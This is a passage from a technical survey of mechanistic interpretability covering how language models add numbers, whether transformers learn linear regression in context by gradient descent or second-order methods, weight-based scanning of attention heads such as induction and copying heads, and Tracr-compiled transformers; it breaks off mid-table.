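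When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture from random weights, it showed no Fourier features and was less accurate. When they started with embeddings from an already trained model, it reached perfect test accuracy. They also found strong periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the embeddings of many other language models. These periods are easier to search for than those of the modulo-113 network, because they come from the decimal system rather than from random starting weights. But the embeddings already have these periods before any training specifically on sums, so finding them doesn't show that a model uses them to add.

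Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied addition in three models that had received no extra training on it. GPT-J correctly answered 80.5% of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. The researchers described each number a by nine values: a itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this a helix, after the path of a point that circles while moving steadily along a line.

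To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they gave it a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activations with either the right number's activations, which is an interchange intervention, or an approximation of them. They measured how much each kind of replacement raised the right answer's score, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts, and used the best layer for each.

| Replacement for the first number's activations | Rise in the right answer's score |
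|---|---|
| Real activations | 8.34 |
| Helix, nine values | 7.21 |
| Circles only, eight values | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which activations vary most | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix preserved most of the information the model needed for addition, and more than the nine most variable directions did. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. On some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5 and division by 5, the original helix did worse than the most variable directions, so it probably doesn't capture everything these models represent about numbers.

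Kantamneni and Tegmark also propose how GPT-J adds. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position in the text. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. Twenty of the model's 448 attention heads accounted for 84% of the heads' total effect.

The researchers call this the Clock algorithm and treat the helix for a + b as compelling evidence that all three models use it. But the Pizza algorithm also produces the cosine and sine of a + b, scaled by a factor that depends on a − b. The helix is therefore better evidence for addition by rotation than for Clock specifically. The replacement experiments used only sums that the model answered correctly, so they don't explain why GPT-J gets one sum in five wrong.

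### Many heuristics or one algorithm

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) explains the same three models very differently. It argues that they use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm, with individual neurons responding to simple patterns and raising the scores of matching answers. For example, a neuron in layer 30 raises the scores of "5", "005" and "05". The paper assigns it two heuristics, one for results that match the pattern 005 and one for results from 4 to 6.

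The two accounts may partly describe the same thing at different scales. A neuron that reads the period-10 circle could respond to every result ending in 5, and so look like a heuristic about last digits. A neuron that reads the linear part of the helix could look like a heuristic about ranges. The accounts disagree mainly on whether the neurons together follow one rule for all sums. If they do, an analyst who has identified the rule can predict the model's answers to new sums. If each neuron instead covers its own set of cases, the model may fail on sums that no neuron covers.

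More recent work supports a shared mechanism in at least one model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 8 and 6 with the same neurons and decimal periods that it uses for ordinary sums, rather than with a circle of period 12, and then converts 14 into February. It treats weekdays and hours the same way, so a 12-hour Clock would be the wrong algorithm to look for in this model. The researchers also moved activations between ordinary sums and questions about months, which changed the answers predictably.

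The spectrum is also a limited way to compare models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that language models can represent numbers similarly but differ fundamentally in the structure that makes those representations useful. In models trained from scratch on addition, whether Fourier structure emerged depended on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into the units a model reads. This may help explain why Zhou and colleagues found no Fourier features in their model trained from scratch, while Nanda and colleagues found them in a network that read each number as one unit and added with a modulus.

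Language models may also use something closer to the written method. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, reviews evidence that models have separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits, even when they read a three-digit number as a single token. It also cites work on long additions in which wrong answers tended to be off by one. The proposed explanation is that the model stores the carry as a continuous signal, so a little noise can push it past the boundary to the next digit.

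## Transformers trained on linear regression

Researchers have also searched transformers for algorithms that learn from data, such as gradient descent. They look for these algorithms by studying in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its input. The model's weights stay fixed, so any such learning has to happen in its activations. For instance, a language model that reads three English words with their French translations may then translate a fourth.

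Linear regression is a convenient test because its algorithms are few and well understood. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) draws 20 hidden coefficients w at random, along with random inputs x of 20 numbers each. To get each answer y, it multiplies every number in the input by the matching coefficient and adds the results. The transformer reads x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, followed by a new x, and predicts the y for that x. Every prompt has new coefficients, so the transformer can't memorise them during training.

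### Four candidate algorithms

If each input x is a single number, the candidate algorithms need only two sums from the examples, the sum S of all x² and the sum b of all xy.

| Algorithm | Formula |
|---|---|
| Least squares | w = S⁻¹b |
| Ridge regression | w = (S + λI)⁻¹b |
| Gradient descent | wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η(Swₖ − b) |
| Newton's iteration | Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − MₖSMₖ, with wₖ = Mₖb |

When the inputs are single numbers, S⁻¹ is 1/S and I is 1. For longer inputs, S and M are matrices and b is a list, but the formulas stay the same. Least squares minimises the sum of squared errors. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ on large coefficients, which helps when the data are noisy. Gradient descent repeatedly moves w a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Newton's iteration improves an estimate M of S⁻¹. It is a second-order method, meaning it uses the curvature of the error as well as its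 slope.

Suppose the hidden rule is y = 2x and the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4). Then S = 5 and b = 10, and least squares gives w = 2 immediately. With η = 0.1, w₀ = 0 and M₀ = 0.1, the other two methods approach the same answer as follows:

| Step | Gradient descent | Newton's iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.992 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 1.99997 |

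Gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step, while Newton's iteration squares the error as a fraction of the right answer, giving 1/2, 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256. In this example, gradient descent passes through every value that Newton's iteration produces, reaching 1.992 at step 8 and 1.99997 at step 16. The two methods can therefore be distinguished by how fast they progress, but not by a single intermediate value.

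### Comparing predictions

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) compared the behaviour of transformers with that of candidate algorithms. Regression predictions can be close without being identical, whereas a cipher's output either matches the reference or doesn't, so the researchers needed measures of distance. One was the average squared difference between the transformer's predictions and a candidate's. For the other, they kept the examples fixed, collected the transformer's predictions for many new inputs, fitted the coefficients that best explained those predictions, and compared them with the candidate's coefficients.

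Their main transformer had 16 layers, and each input was a list of eight numbers. On data without noise, its predictions closely matched those of least squares for almost any number of examples. One step of gradient descent and averaging the nearest examples both matched its predictions much less closely.

Prompts with fewer than eight examples are especially informative because many sets of coefficients fit them perfectly. For example, if x = (1, 1) has the answer 2, the coefficients could be (1, 1) or (2, 0), which give different predictions for x = (1, 0). Least squares conventionally chooses the smallest coefficients that fit, here (1, 1), and the transformer's predictions consistently matched the predictions those coefficients give.

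Adding noise to the answers changed which predictor best matched the transformer. If the noise has variance σ² and the hidden coefficients have variance τ², the statistically best predictor is ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ². This value of λ also matched the transformer best at every noise level tested.

The algorithm that the transformers most closely matched also changed with depth. On noise-free data, one-layer transformers were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the fit was poor. Those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares.

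The matches for deep transformers are weak evidence of how they calculate their answers. Training rewards accurate predictions, and the best-matching candidates were the most accurate predictors possible for each kind of data, so any successful method would have matched them. A close average match can also hide disagreements on unusual inputs. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that inputs designed to mislead a transformer on linear regression work poorly against classical algorithms, and even against transformers trained from other random starting weights.

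Akyürek and colleagues therefore also looked for intermediate values. They trained probes, which are small separate networks, to predict chosen quantities from the activations. The probes could recover b from about layer 7 and the least-squares coefficients from about layer 12, the same order in which the formula computes them.

But a value can be present in the activations without contributing to the answer. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained a transformer to find a given digit of a number N written in base B. The textbook method divides N by a power of B, and probes recovered this quotient accurately at the position in the prompt that specified which digit to find. They then replaced what the output positions read from there with the corresponding information from another prompt. The answer never changed when the other prompt differed only in N or B, but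 when it specified a different digit, the model gave the other prompt's answer in 99.84% of cases. So the output positions were reading which digit to find from that part of the prompt, not the quotient. Akyürek and colleagues did not run this kind of test, so their probe results are only suggestive.

### One layer as one step of gradient descent

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, compared weights as well as predictions. They used linear attention, which multiplies the copied information by the raw match scores instead of converting the scores into proportions.

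Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent gives w = ηb, so the prediction for a new input x is

η(x₁x)y₁ + η(x₂x)y₂ + …

A linear attention head can compute this sum directly. Each position holds one example's x and y. The head's weights make xᵢx the match score and yᵢ the copied information, and they include the constant factor η. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the new input 3, the prediction is 0.1 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 3. This agrees with the table above, where w = 1 after one step.

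The same layer subtracts the new w's prediction from each yᵢ, leaving 1 and 2. A second identical layer therefore adds 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5, bringing the prediction after two steps to 4.5.

The construction shows what such a layer can do. To find out what training produces, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on prompts with ten examples. Its predictions on 10,000 new tasks almost perfectly matched those of one gradient step with the best step size. On inputs from a wider range than in training, the trained layer and the gradient step became less accurate in the same way.

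Once the researchers had corrected for scale, they could see by eye that the trained weights also matched the constructed ones. They had to correct for scale because only certain products of the layer's weight matrices affect its output, so one rescaling can cancel another, as in the XOR network. A layer with the average of the trained and constructed weights performed just as well. These results are much stronger evidence than similar predictions, but they come from a very restricted network. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports a proof that one gradient step is the best a single linear attention layer can do when the inputs follow a normal distribution.

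The match was weaker for more realistic networks. A single head with ordinary attention could not perform as well as gradient descent. Two heads came closer, because their weights partly cancelled the distortion caused by converting attention scores to proportions.

Deeper linear transformers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant they called GD++, which also rescales the inputs after each step. For a two-layer transformer that used the same weights in both layers, averaging the trained and constructed weights still worked. For a five-layer transformer with separate weights in each layer, the predictions matched GD++, but averaging the trained and constructed weights made the result worse.

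### How fast predictions improve across layers

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that transformers improve their predictions too quickly from layer to layer to be using plain gradient descent. They trained a 12-layer transformer with ordinary attention on inputs of 20 numbers. To measure how good its predictions were at each layer, they retrained only the final step that turns activations into a prediction, once per layer. For each layer, they looked for the number of steps at which each candidate algorithm's errors most resembled the transformer's.

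Between layers 3 and 9, each additional layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match each layer grew exponentially, and some layers individually made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The worked example above shows the same pattern, with gradient descent needing 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps to match Newton iterations 1 to 4.

The final predictions were much less decisive. Fu and colleagues measured how similar the errors were on a scale where 1 means the errors are proportional. They also tested an LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time.

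| Candidate | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's iteration | 0.991 | 0.920 |
| Gradient descent | 0.957 | 0.916 |
| Online gradient descent | 0.806 | 0.954 |

Online gradient descent updates w after each example, using only that example. The LSTM's average error was about the same as that of five Newton iterations, which treat early and recent examples alike. But like online gradient descent, the LSTM was more accurate on recent examples than on early ones.

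Another test used data that varied much more in some directions than in others. Gradient descent is slow on such data because its step size must be small enough for the strongest direction. Suppose S is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. With η = 0.01, gradient descent removes the error in the strong direction in one step, but only 1% of the remaining error per step in the weak one. It needs 459 steps to bring the weak direction's error below 1%. Newton's iteration, starting from M₀ = 0.01 in both directions, needs nine. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, where the ratio was also 100, gradient descent took about 2,000 steps. The transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, the same number as on evenly spread data.

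This is good evidence against plain gradient descent, but it doesn't show that the transformer uses Newton's iteration specifically. The transformer kept pace equally well with BFGS, another method that estimates curvature, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method. They also proved that a transformer can carry out Newton's iteration, but their construction performs one iteration per layer, so it doesn't explain the three per layer they observed.

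### The dispute over the name

*Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) proved that GD++ is a second-order method, because rescaling the inputs makes their spread more even across directions. For example, if S is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, the ratio is 100. Multiplying the inputs by 1 − 0.5S changes these values to 0.25 and 0.0099, which reduces the ratio to about 25. Gradient descent then converges much faster on the rescaled data.

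The two groups' findings are therefore closer than the terms "gradient descent" and "second-order method" make them sound. Von Oswald and colleagues' deeper transformers didn't use plain gradient descent either. The groups also used different types of attention: most of von Oswald and colleagues' experiments used linear attention, while Fu and colleagues used ordinary attention.

*Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues, 2025) looked for the learned algorithm without choosing a candidate in advance. The researchers trained linear transformers to fill in a missing block of a matrix, a task that includes regression as a special case. They then reduced eight heads per layer to one, rounded similar weights to shared values and set the smallest to zero, checking that performance didn't suffer. The remaining weights were so regular that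 three numbers described each layer, and they could write the layer as a short formula. The formula reproduced the activations in every layer with an average squared difference below 0.0006.

In the regression case, this formula is the same as GD++. Von Oswald and colleagues had interpreted it as a form of gradient descent, while Lutz and colleagues related it to Newton's iteration and proved that it converges at a second-order rate. The update rule for a linear transformer is fairly well established, though researchers disagree about what to call it. An analyst searching for "gradient descent" would have to decide whether this rule counts.

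Transformers could in principle use other algorithms. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that two linear attention layers can perform one step of Newton's iteration. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) points out that gradient descent in effect carries out the division b/S by repeated multiplication and addition. The paper constructs a transformer that computes the exact solution instead, and *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) extends this to attention that sees only earlier positions. These constructions add candidate algorithms, but they don't show that training finds them.

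### Whether language models do the same

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that these results reveal little about real language models. Researchers trained the regression transformers on the same task they tested, whereas language models learn to predict ordinary text and acquire in-context learning along the way.

Shen and colleagues also argued that the constructed weights are unrealistic. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in some matrices would have to be zero, but the real matrices contain far fewer values near zero. This objection is weak because, as von Oswald and colleagues had already noted, only the products of the matrices need to match. Matrices with few zeros can have the same products, so counting zeros tests for only one form of the weights.

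Their argument about order is harder to answer. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all examples, so their order makes no difference, but rearranging the examples often changes a language model's answers. One reply is that some constructions process examples one at a time. According to *Beyond the Black Box*, attention restricted to earlier positions leads to online gradient descent, which depends on order. Shen and colleagues tested two order-sensitive ways of fine-tuning LLaMA-7B (training it further on the examples) and found that in-context learning was still more sensitive to order. But fine-tuning changes the model's weights, while the constructions update a small regression model held in the activations.

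The same limitation affects their main experiment. On four text-classification datasets, they gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, and compared its ten most likely next words. The prompted and fine-tuned versions shared fewer of these words than two prompted versions given the examples in different orders. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model and parts of single layers, but could not test every part that might act as a hidden regression model. They concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis". Von Oswald and colleagues had expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

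Later work hasn't settled the question. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) describes the debate as ongoing and finds that language models use general pattern matching but also depend on the statistics of the patterns. *Learning without training* (2025) notes that studies of ordinary transformers have largely used prompts made of input-output pairs, which excludes many real prompts. In *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026), in-context learning behaved similarly both to gradient descent and to classifiers that copy the answers of the nearest examples, so the similarity can't establish that a model uses either method.

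*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer difference in language models taught the rules of artificial languages. Repeating the examples made in-context learning worse but did not harm fine-tuning. In linear regression, repeating every example the same number of times does not change the average error for any choice of coefficients, so it would not change the answer given by gradient descent on that average or by least squares.

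## Attention heads identified from their weights

Most of what an attention head does is matrix multiplication, so researchers can work out part of its function from its weights, without running the network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) developed the basic method on small transformers with attention heads but no layers of neurons. Later researchers turned it into something close to a signature scanner, which checks every head in a language model against a list of known operations.

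### Two products

A head has four weight matrices. Let x be the list of numbers at the current position in the text and y the list at an earlier position. The query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K turn these into two shorter lists. The head multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get the match score:

match score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y) = xᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)y

where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Once the scores are proportions, each earlier position contributes its share of

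W_O W_V y

where W_V and W_O are the value and output matrices. The query-key product W_QᵀW_K therefore determines where the head copies from, and the output-value product W_O W_V determines what it writes. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* gives the sizes for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) lists 768 numbers per position and 64 per query or key, so both products are 768 × 768 matrices.

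As in the linear attention layers of the previous section, only the products of the weight matrices affect a head's output, so an analyst has to compare heads by their products. Suppose a tiny head has W_Q = (2, 4) and W_K = (3, 1), and another has W_Q = (4, 8) and W_K = (1.5, 0.5). Both query-key products have the rows (6, 2) and (12, 4), so the heads always give the same match scores. In a real head, W_Q can be multiplied by any invertible 64 × 64 matrix without changing the product, as long as W_K is adjusted to cancel it.

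The products still depend on how a particular model arranges its 768 numbers. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the space these numbers define, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. To compare heads from different models, an analyst can express the products in terms of tokens (words or word fragments). For the output-value product, the analyst multiplies by the embeddings on one side and the unembedding on the other. The unembedding is the matrix that turns activations into a score for every possible next token. The result is a table with one row and one column per token, where each entry shows how much attending to one token raises the score of another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table for a single head has 2.5 billion entries.

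### Copying heads

A copying head raises the score of whatever token it attends to. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in a one-layer model used much of their capacity for copying. They used eigenvalues to detect it without reading billions of matrix entries. A number λ is an eigenvalue of a matrix M if Mv = λv for some list of numbers v, not all zero, which means that multiplying by M only rescales v. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own score.

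The copying score is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values. It is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. A random matrix should score near 0, because it has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

Here are four invented heads for a vocabulary of two tokens:

| Head | Effect of attending to "cat" | Effect of attending to "dog" | Eigenvalues | Score |
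|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | cat +2, dog +1 | cat +1, dog +2 | 3, 1 | 1 |
| Swaps | cat 0, dog +1 | cat +1, dog 0 | 1, −1 | 0 |
| Suppresses | cat −2, dog −1 | cat −1, dog −2 | −3, −1 | −1 |
| Always favours "cat" | cat +4, dog −2 | cat +3, dog −1 | 2, 1 | 1 |

For the copying head, the list (1, 1) becomes (3, 3) and (1, −1) stays the same, so the eigenvalues are 3 and 1.

The last head is a false positive, since it gets a perfect copying score although attending to "dog" lowers the output score of "dog". Elhage and colleagues warned that such matrices exist and treated positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying "on average" rather than proof. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model were copying heads, which matched what they found by inspecting the weights by hand. They also noted that copying is hard to define, since some heads in larger models copy only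 a word's gender, number or tense.

The calculation takes little compute despite the size of the table. The products AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so a researcher can reorder the four matrices whose product is the table and work with a 64 × 64 matrix instead.

### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues also found a small algorithm that uses two heads in different layers. Suppose a text reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the next position, so the position of "sat" also records that "cat" came before it. At the second "cat", a later head, called an induction head, attends to the position that follows the first "cat" and raises the score of "sat" as the next token. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

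In the weights of an induction head, the output-value product should copy tokens, and the query-key product, multiplied by the earlier head's output-value product, should match identical tokens. Both properties correspond to mostly positive eigenvalues. In a two-layer model, all the induction heads scored very high on both tests.

A software error affected the researchers' diagram of which heads feed into which. They had reordered a product of matrices before calculating its size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), but reordering can change the size, even though it preserves quantities such as eigenvalues. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the circuit is more complex than it had seemed.

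Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) extended the search to larger models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They defined induction heads by behaviour because layers of neurons make the weights much harder to analyse. To test for matching, they repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and put a start token in front. At each token, an induction head should attend to the tokens that followed it in earlier repeats. The matching score is the average attention the head gives to those positions.

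A separate test measures copying on 25 random tokens without repetition. It takes the head's change to each token's score, subtracts the average change, ignores negative results, and calculates what share of the remaining increase goes to the token the head is attending to. An induction head has to do well on both tests.

Olsson and colleagues explain that the tokens are random because a simple copying head might otherwise pass the test by attending to words that plausibly come next. In random text, the next token can be predicted only from the repetition.

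*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used these tests to check whether certain heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that respond to an opinion in the prompt were merely induction heads. It counted a head as an induction head if it was in the top 5% on both scores, and concluded that the opinion heads were not induction heads. However, a percentile cutoff is relative, so it can select a model's highest-scoring heads even if none of them scores very high.

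### When weights and behaviour disagree

In small models without layers of neurons, Olsson and colleagues found that the behavioural scores correlated well with scores computed from the weights. But the two kinds of score measure different things and can give conflicting results for the same head.

The head that always favours "cat" has a perfect eigenvalue score. Its behavioural copying score is also perfect if a test makes it attend to "cat", but is the lowest possible if the test makes it attend to "dog". In the "dog" test, the changes are +3 for "cat" and −1 for "dog". Subtracting their average leaves +2 and −2, so none of the increase goes to the attended token.

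A genuine copying head can also fail a behavioural test. Induction heads tend to attend to the first token when they find no match, and in Elhage and colleagues' models that token was a special start token. Olsson and colleagues forgot to include a start token in their copying test, and noted that some heads that match earlier tokens in real text would therefore score unusually low on the test sequences.

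Some tests examine only where a head attends, which is half of the algorithm. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) measures "induction strength" as the attention a head gives to the correct label minus the attention it gives to the incorrect one. A head that attended to the correct label but wrote something unrelated would still score highly.

Olsson and colleagues' weight score for matching also isn't computed from the weights alone. To find the earlier heads that attend to the previous token, they ran the model on an example text and gave the heads that did so most more influence on the score.

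### Scanning for a list of operations

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, turned the token table into a general scanner called MAPS. The user describes an operation with pairs of tokens. For "country to capital", the pairs include France and Paris, and Egypt and Cairo. For each head, MAPS looks up the row for "France" and checks whether "Paris" is among the highest-scoring tokens. The head's score is the percentage of pairs that pass:

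score = pairs whose second token is in the top k ÷ all pairs

For most operations, k was 10 in models with vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens and 25 in the Llama models, which have about 130,000. A head counts as implementing an operation if it scores at least 15%. MAPS can also find heads that suppress an answer, by checking the lowest-scoring tokens instead.

A head with random scores would put "Paris" in the top 10 of 50,000 tokens once in 5,000 tries, so chance matches are unlikely to reach 15% of pairs. Elhelo and Geva also compared thresholds on randomly initialised heads before choosing this one. But random heads are an easy comparison. A trained head that raises many words related to the one it reads might meet the threshold for several operations without specifically implementing any of them. The threshold is also lenient, since a head can fail on 85% of the pairs and still count.

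The researchers tested 20 operations on GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, two Pythia models and two Llama-3.1 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The operations included copying, finding a word's first letter, forming the past tense, naming a country's language and translating English into French. Most were more like table lookups than multi-step algorithms.

The MAPS paper tested whether its scores predicted behaviour by running the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checking which tokens each head promoted at the last word. For Llama-3.1 8B, it calculated the correlation across heads between this behavioural score and the MAPS score, once with each head attending only to the last word and once with its normal attention.

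| Operation | Attention to last word only | Normal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Word to first letter | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Word to compound | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Product to company | 0.46 | 0.49 |

The correlations in the second column are understandably lower, because MAPS examines only the output-value product and a head may copy from a word other than the last. Most correlations were above 0.7 when the head attended only to the last word.

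Elhelo and Geva then removed the highest-scoring heads for an operation and measured how often the model still gave the right answer. As a comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen other heads. The results for Pythia 12B include:

| Operation | All heads present | Selected heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% |
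| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% |
| Name copying | 100% | 24% | 100% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% |

Removing the capital heads did not reduce accuracy on unrelated tasks, but removing the comparative heads reduced it from 92% to 63%, so those heads also contribute to other tasks. In the Llama models, removing the selected heads often had a smaller effect, but for 9 of 11 operations the effect was still larger than in the two comparisons. The experiments removed up to 150 heads at once (250 in the largest model). They show that MAPS selects the right group of heads much better than chance, but not that every head in the group performs the operation.

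MAPS also found all the heads that earlier circuit-discovery studies had identified in the small and medium versions of GPT-2 as copying names, suppressing names or supplying capitals. It found 25 more heads in the small model and 46 more in the medium one that appeared to do similar things. Each earlier study had traced a particular task, so it wasn't designed to find heads that perform the same operation in other tasks. The extra heads may therefore be real, but the counts don't show how many are false positives.

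A user without a list of operations can use MAPS to find the 30 tokens that a head affects most and the five tokens that each of them promotes. Elhelo and Geva gave such lists for 2,224 heads to the language model GPT-4o, which described a pattern in 62% of them. One head, for instance, turned "day" into "month" and "month" into "year". In 80% of cases, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern.

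### What the token table leaves out

MAPS can't distinguish an induction head from other copying heads, because the difference is in how its query-key product combines with an earlier head. A scanner could check combinations of heads, but the number of combinations grows quickly with their size. The small GPT-2, with 144 heads in 12 layers, has 9,504 pairs and 380,160 triples of heads in different layers. Several heads may also share one step of an algorithm. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found that heads that copy from the previous token read and write largely separate information. One of these heads put only about 60% of its attention on the previous token.

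A larger gap is the layers of neurons, which Elhage and colleagues estimate contain two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. An analyst can't just multiply the weight matrices through these layers, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function. A scanner for heads would therefore miss the neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark believe build the helix that represents a sum in GPT-J.

The token table also treats every head as if it received the original embeddings, but heads in later layers receive values that earlier layers have changed. For example, successor heads turn "Monday" into "Tuesday". According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), their pattern appears when the analyst passes the embeddings through the first layer of neurons before multiplying them by the head's weights. The analyst has to know about this extra step before running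 the scan.

Elhelo and Geva also tested MAPS on names of several tokens, which the model has to combine before a head can use them. In 53 of 64 combinations of model and operation, the MAPS scores predicted behaviour about as well as for single tokens, or better. In the others, the correlation fell by at most 0.13. This suggests that earlier processing often leaves the relevant information in a form the head can still use. But MAPS found few operations in the early layers, possibly because heads there work with features that don't correspond to vocabulary tokens.

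### Later methods that use only weights

Several methods from 2026 look for a head's main directions instead of checking a list of token pairs. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies singular value decomposition to heads in CLIP, a model that connects images with text. This splits the output-value product into pairs of directions, each with a strength. The head reads from one direction in the pair and writes to the other. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) compares heads by the set of directions each matrix covers. This set stays the same when W_Q and W_K change in the way described above.

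*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) obtains these directions from the weights but explains them by running 5 million tokens of text through the model. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a language model instead has to analyse the heads of a small network from their weights, without running any part of the network.

The query-key product has received less attention. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) analyses it in GPT-2's first layer, where nothing has yet changed the embeddings. Each input is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, so the paper splits every match score into six parts. One part compares the two tokens, another compares their positions, and the rest cover mixed effects and general preferences.

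The researchers looked for heads that rejoin words that the tokenizer has split. For the fragment "iens", head 7 gave its highest token score to " sap" and its second highest to "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". They then checked how well each head's token scores picked out pairs that are common in real text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 scored 0.88 and head 1 scored 0.40.

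The position parts of both heads favoured nearby tokens. On real text, head 7 did attend mostly to nearby tokens, but head 1's attention didn't match its position parts. That head's token scores ranged from about −50 to more than 100 and were highest for a token identical to the current one, while its position scores varied by only about 40. The method depends on learned position embeddings and bias terms, and newer models such as Llama 3 lack these bias terms.

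Many newer models use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of numbers in the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The query-key product then changes with the distance between two tokens. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measures how much it changes. If G(Δ) is the product at distance Δ, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, then

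ρ = average of ‖G(Δ) − G(0)‖² / ‖G(0)‖² over the distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on

For a head with a single pair of numbers and G(0) equal to the identity matrix, a rotation by the angle θ gives a ratio of 2(1 − cos θ), which is 2 for 90 degrees and 0.03 for 10 degrees. A head with ρ = 0 gives two tokens the same match score at every distance in the average.

An induction head has to recognise a repeated token wherever it occurs, so its ρ should be low. Bento confirmed this in four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. The rank correlation between ρ and the behavioural induction score was between −0.55 and −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads were in the lowest 7% of heads by ρ in TinyLlama, but only in the lowest 30% in Mistral-7B.

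Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, so the 30% with the lowest ρ include about 300 candidates for those ten. Bento describes a low ρ as necessary but not sufficient for induction. An analyst could use ρ to rule out most heads in a model and then run the test with repeated random tokens on the rest.

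## Transformers compiled from known programs

Nobody knows how many of the extra heads that MAPS found are false positives, because the model's actual algorithm is unknown. Researchers can avoid this problem by turning a program into weights, so that they know the algorithm in advance. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), does this for transformers. It can translate many different programs, whereas Jane Street built one network for one function.

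### From a program to heads and layers

Tracr compiles programs in RASP, a small language that Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav designed in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. Every RASP variable holds one value for each position in the input. A program can change the value at each position separately, which a layer of neurons can do, or combine values from several positions, which requires an attention head. To combine values, a program uses "select" to choose which positions each position reads from, and "aggregate" to average the values there.

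The main example in the Tracr paper calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

is_x = (tokens == "x")

earlier = select(indices, indices, ≤)

fraction = aggregate(earlier, is_x)

For the input "x a c x", the variables take these values:

| Position | Token | is_x | Positions selected | fraction |
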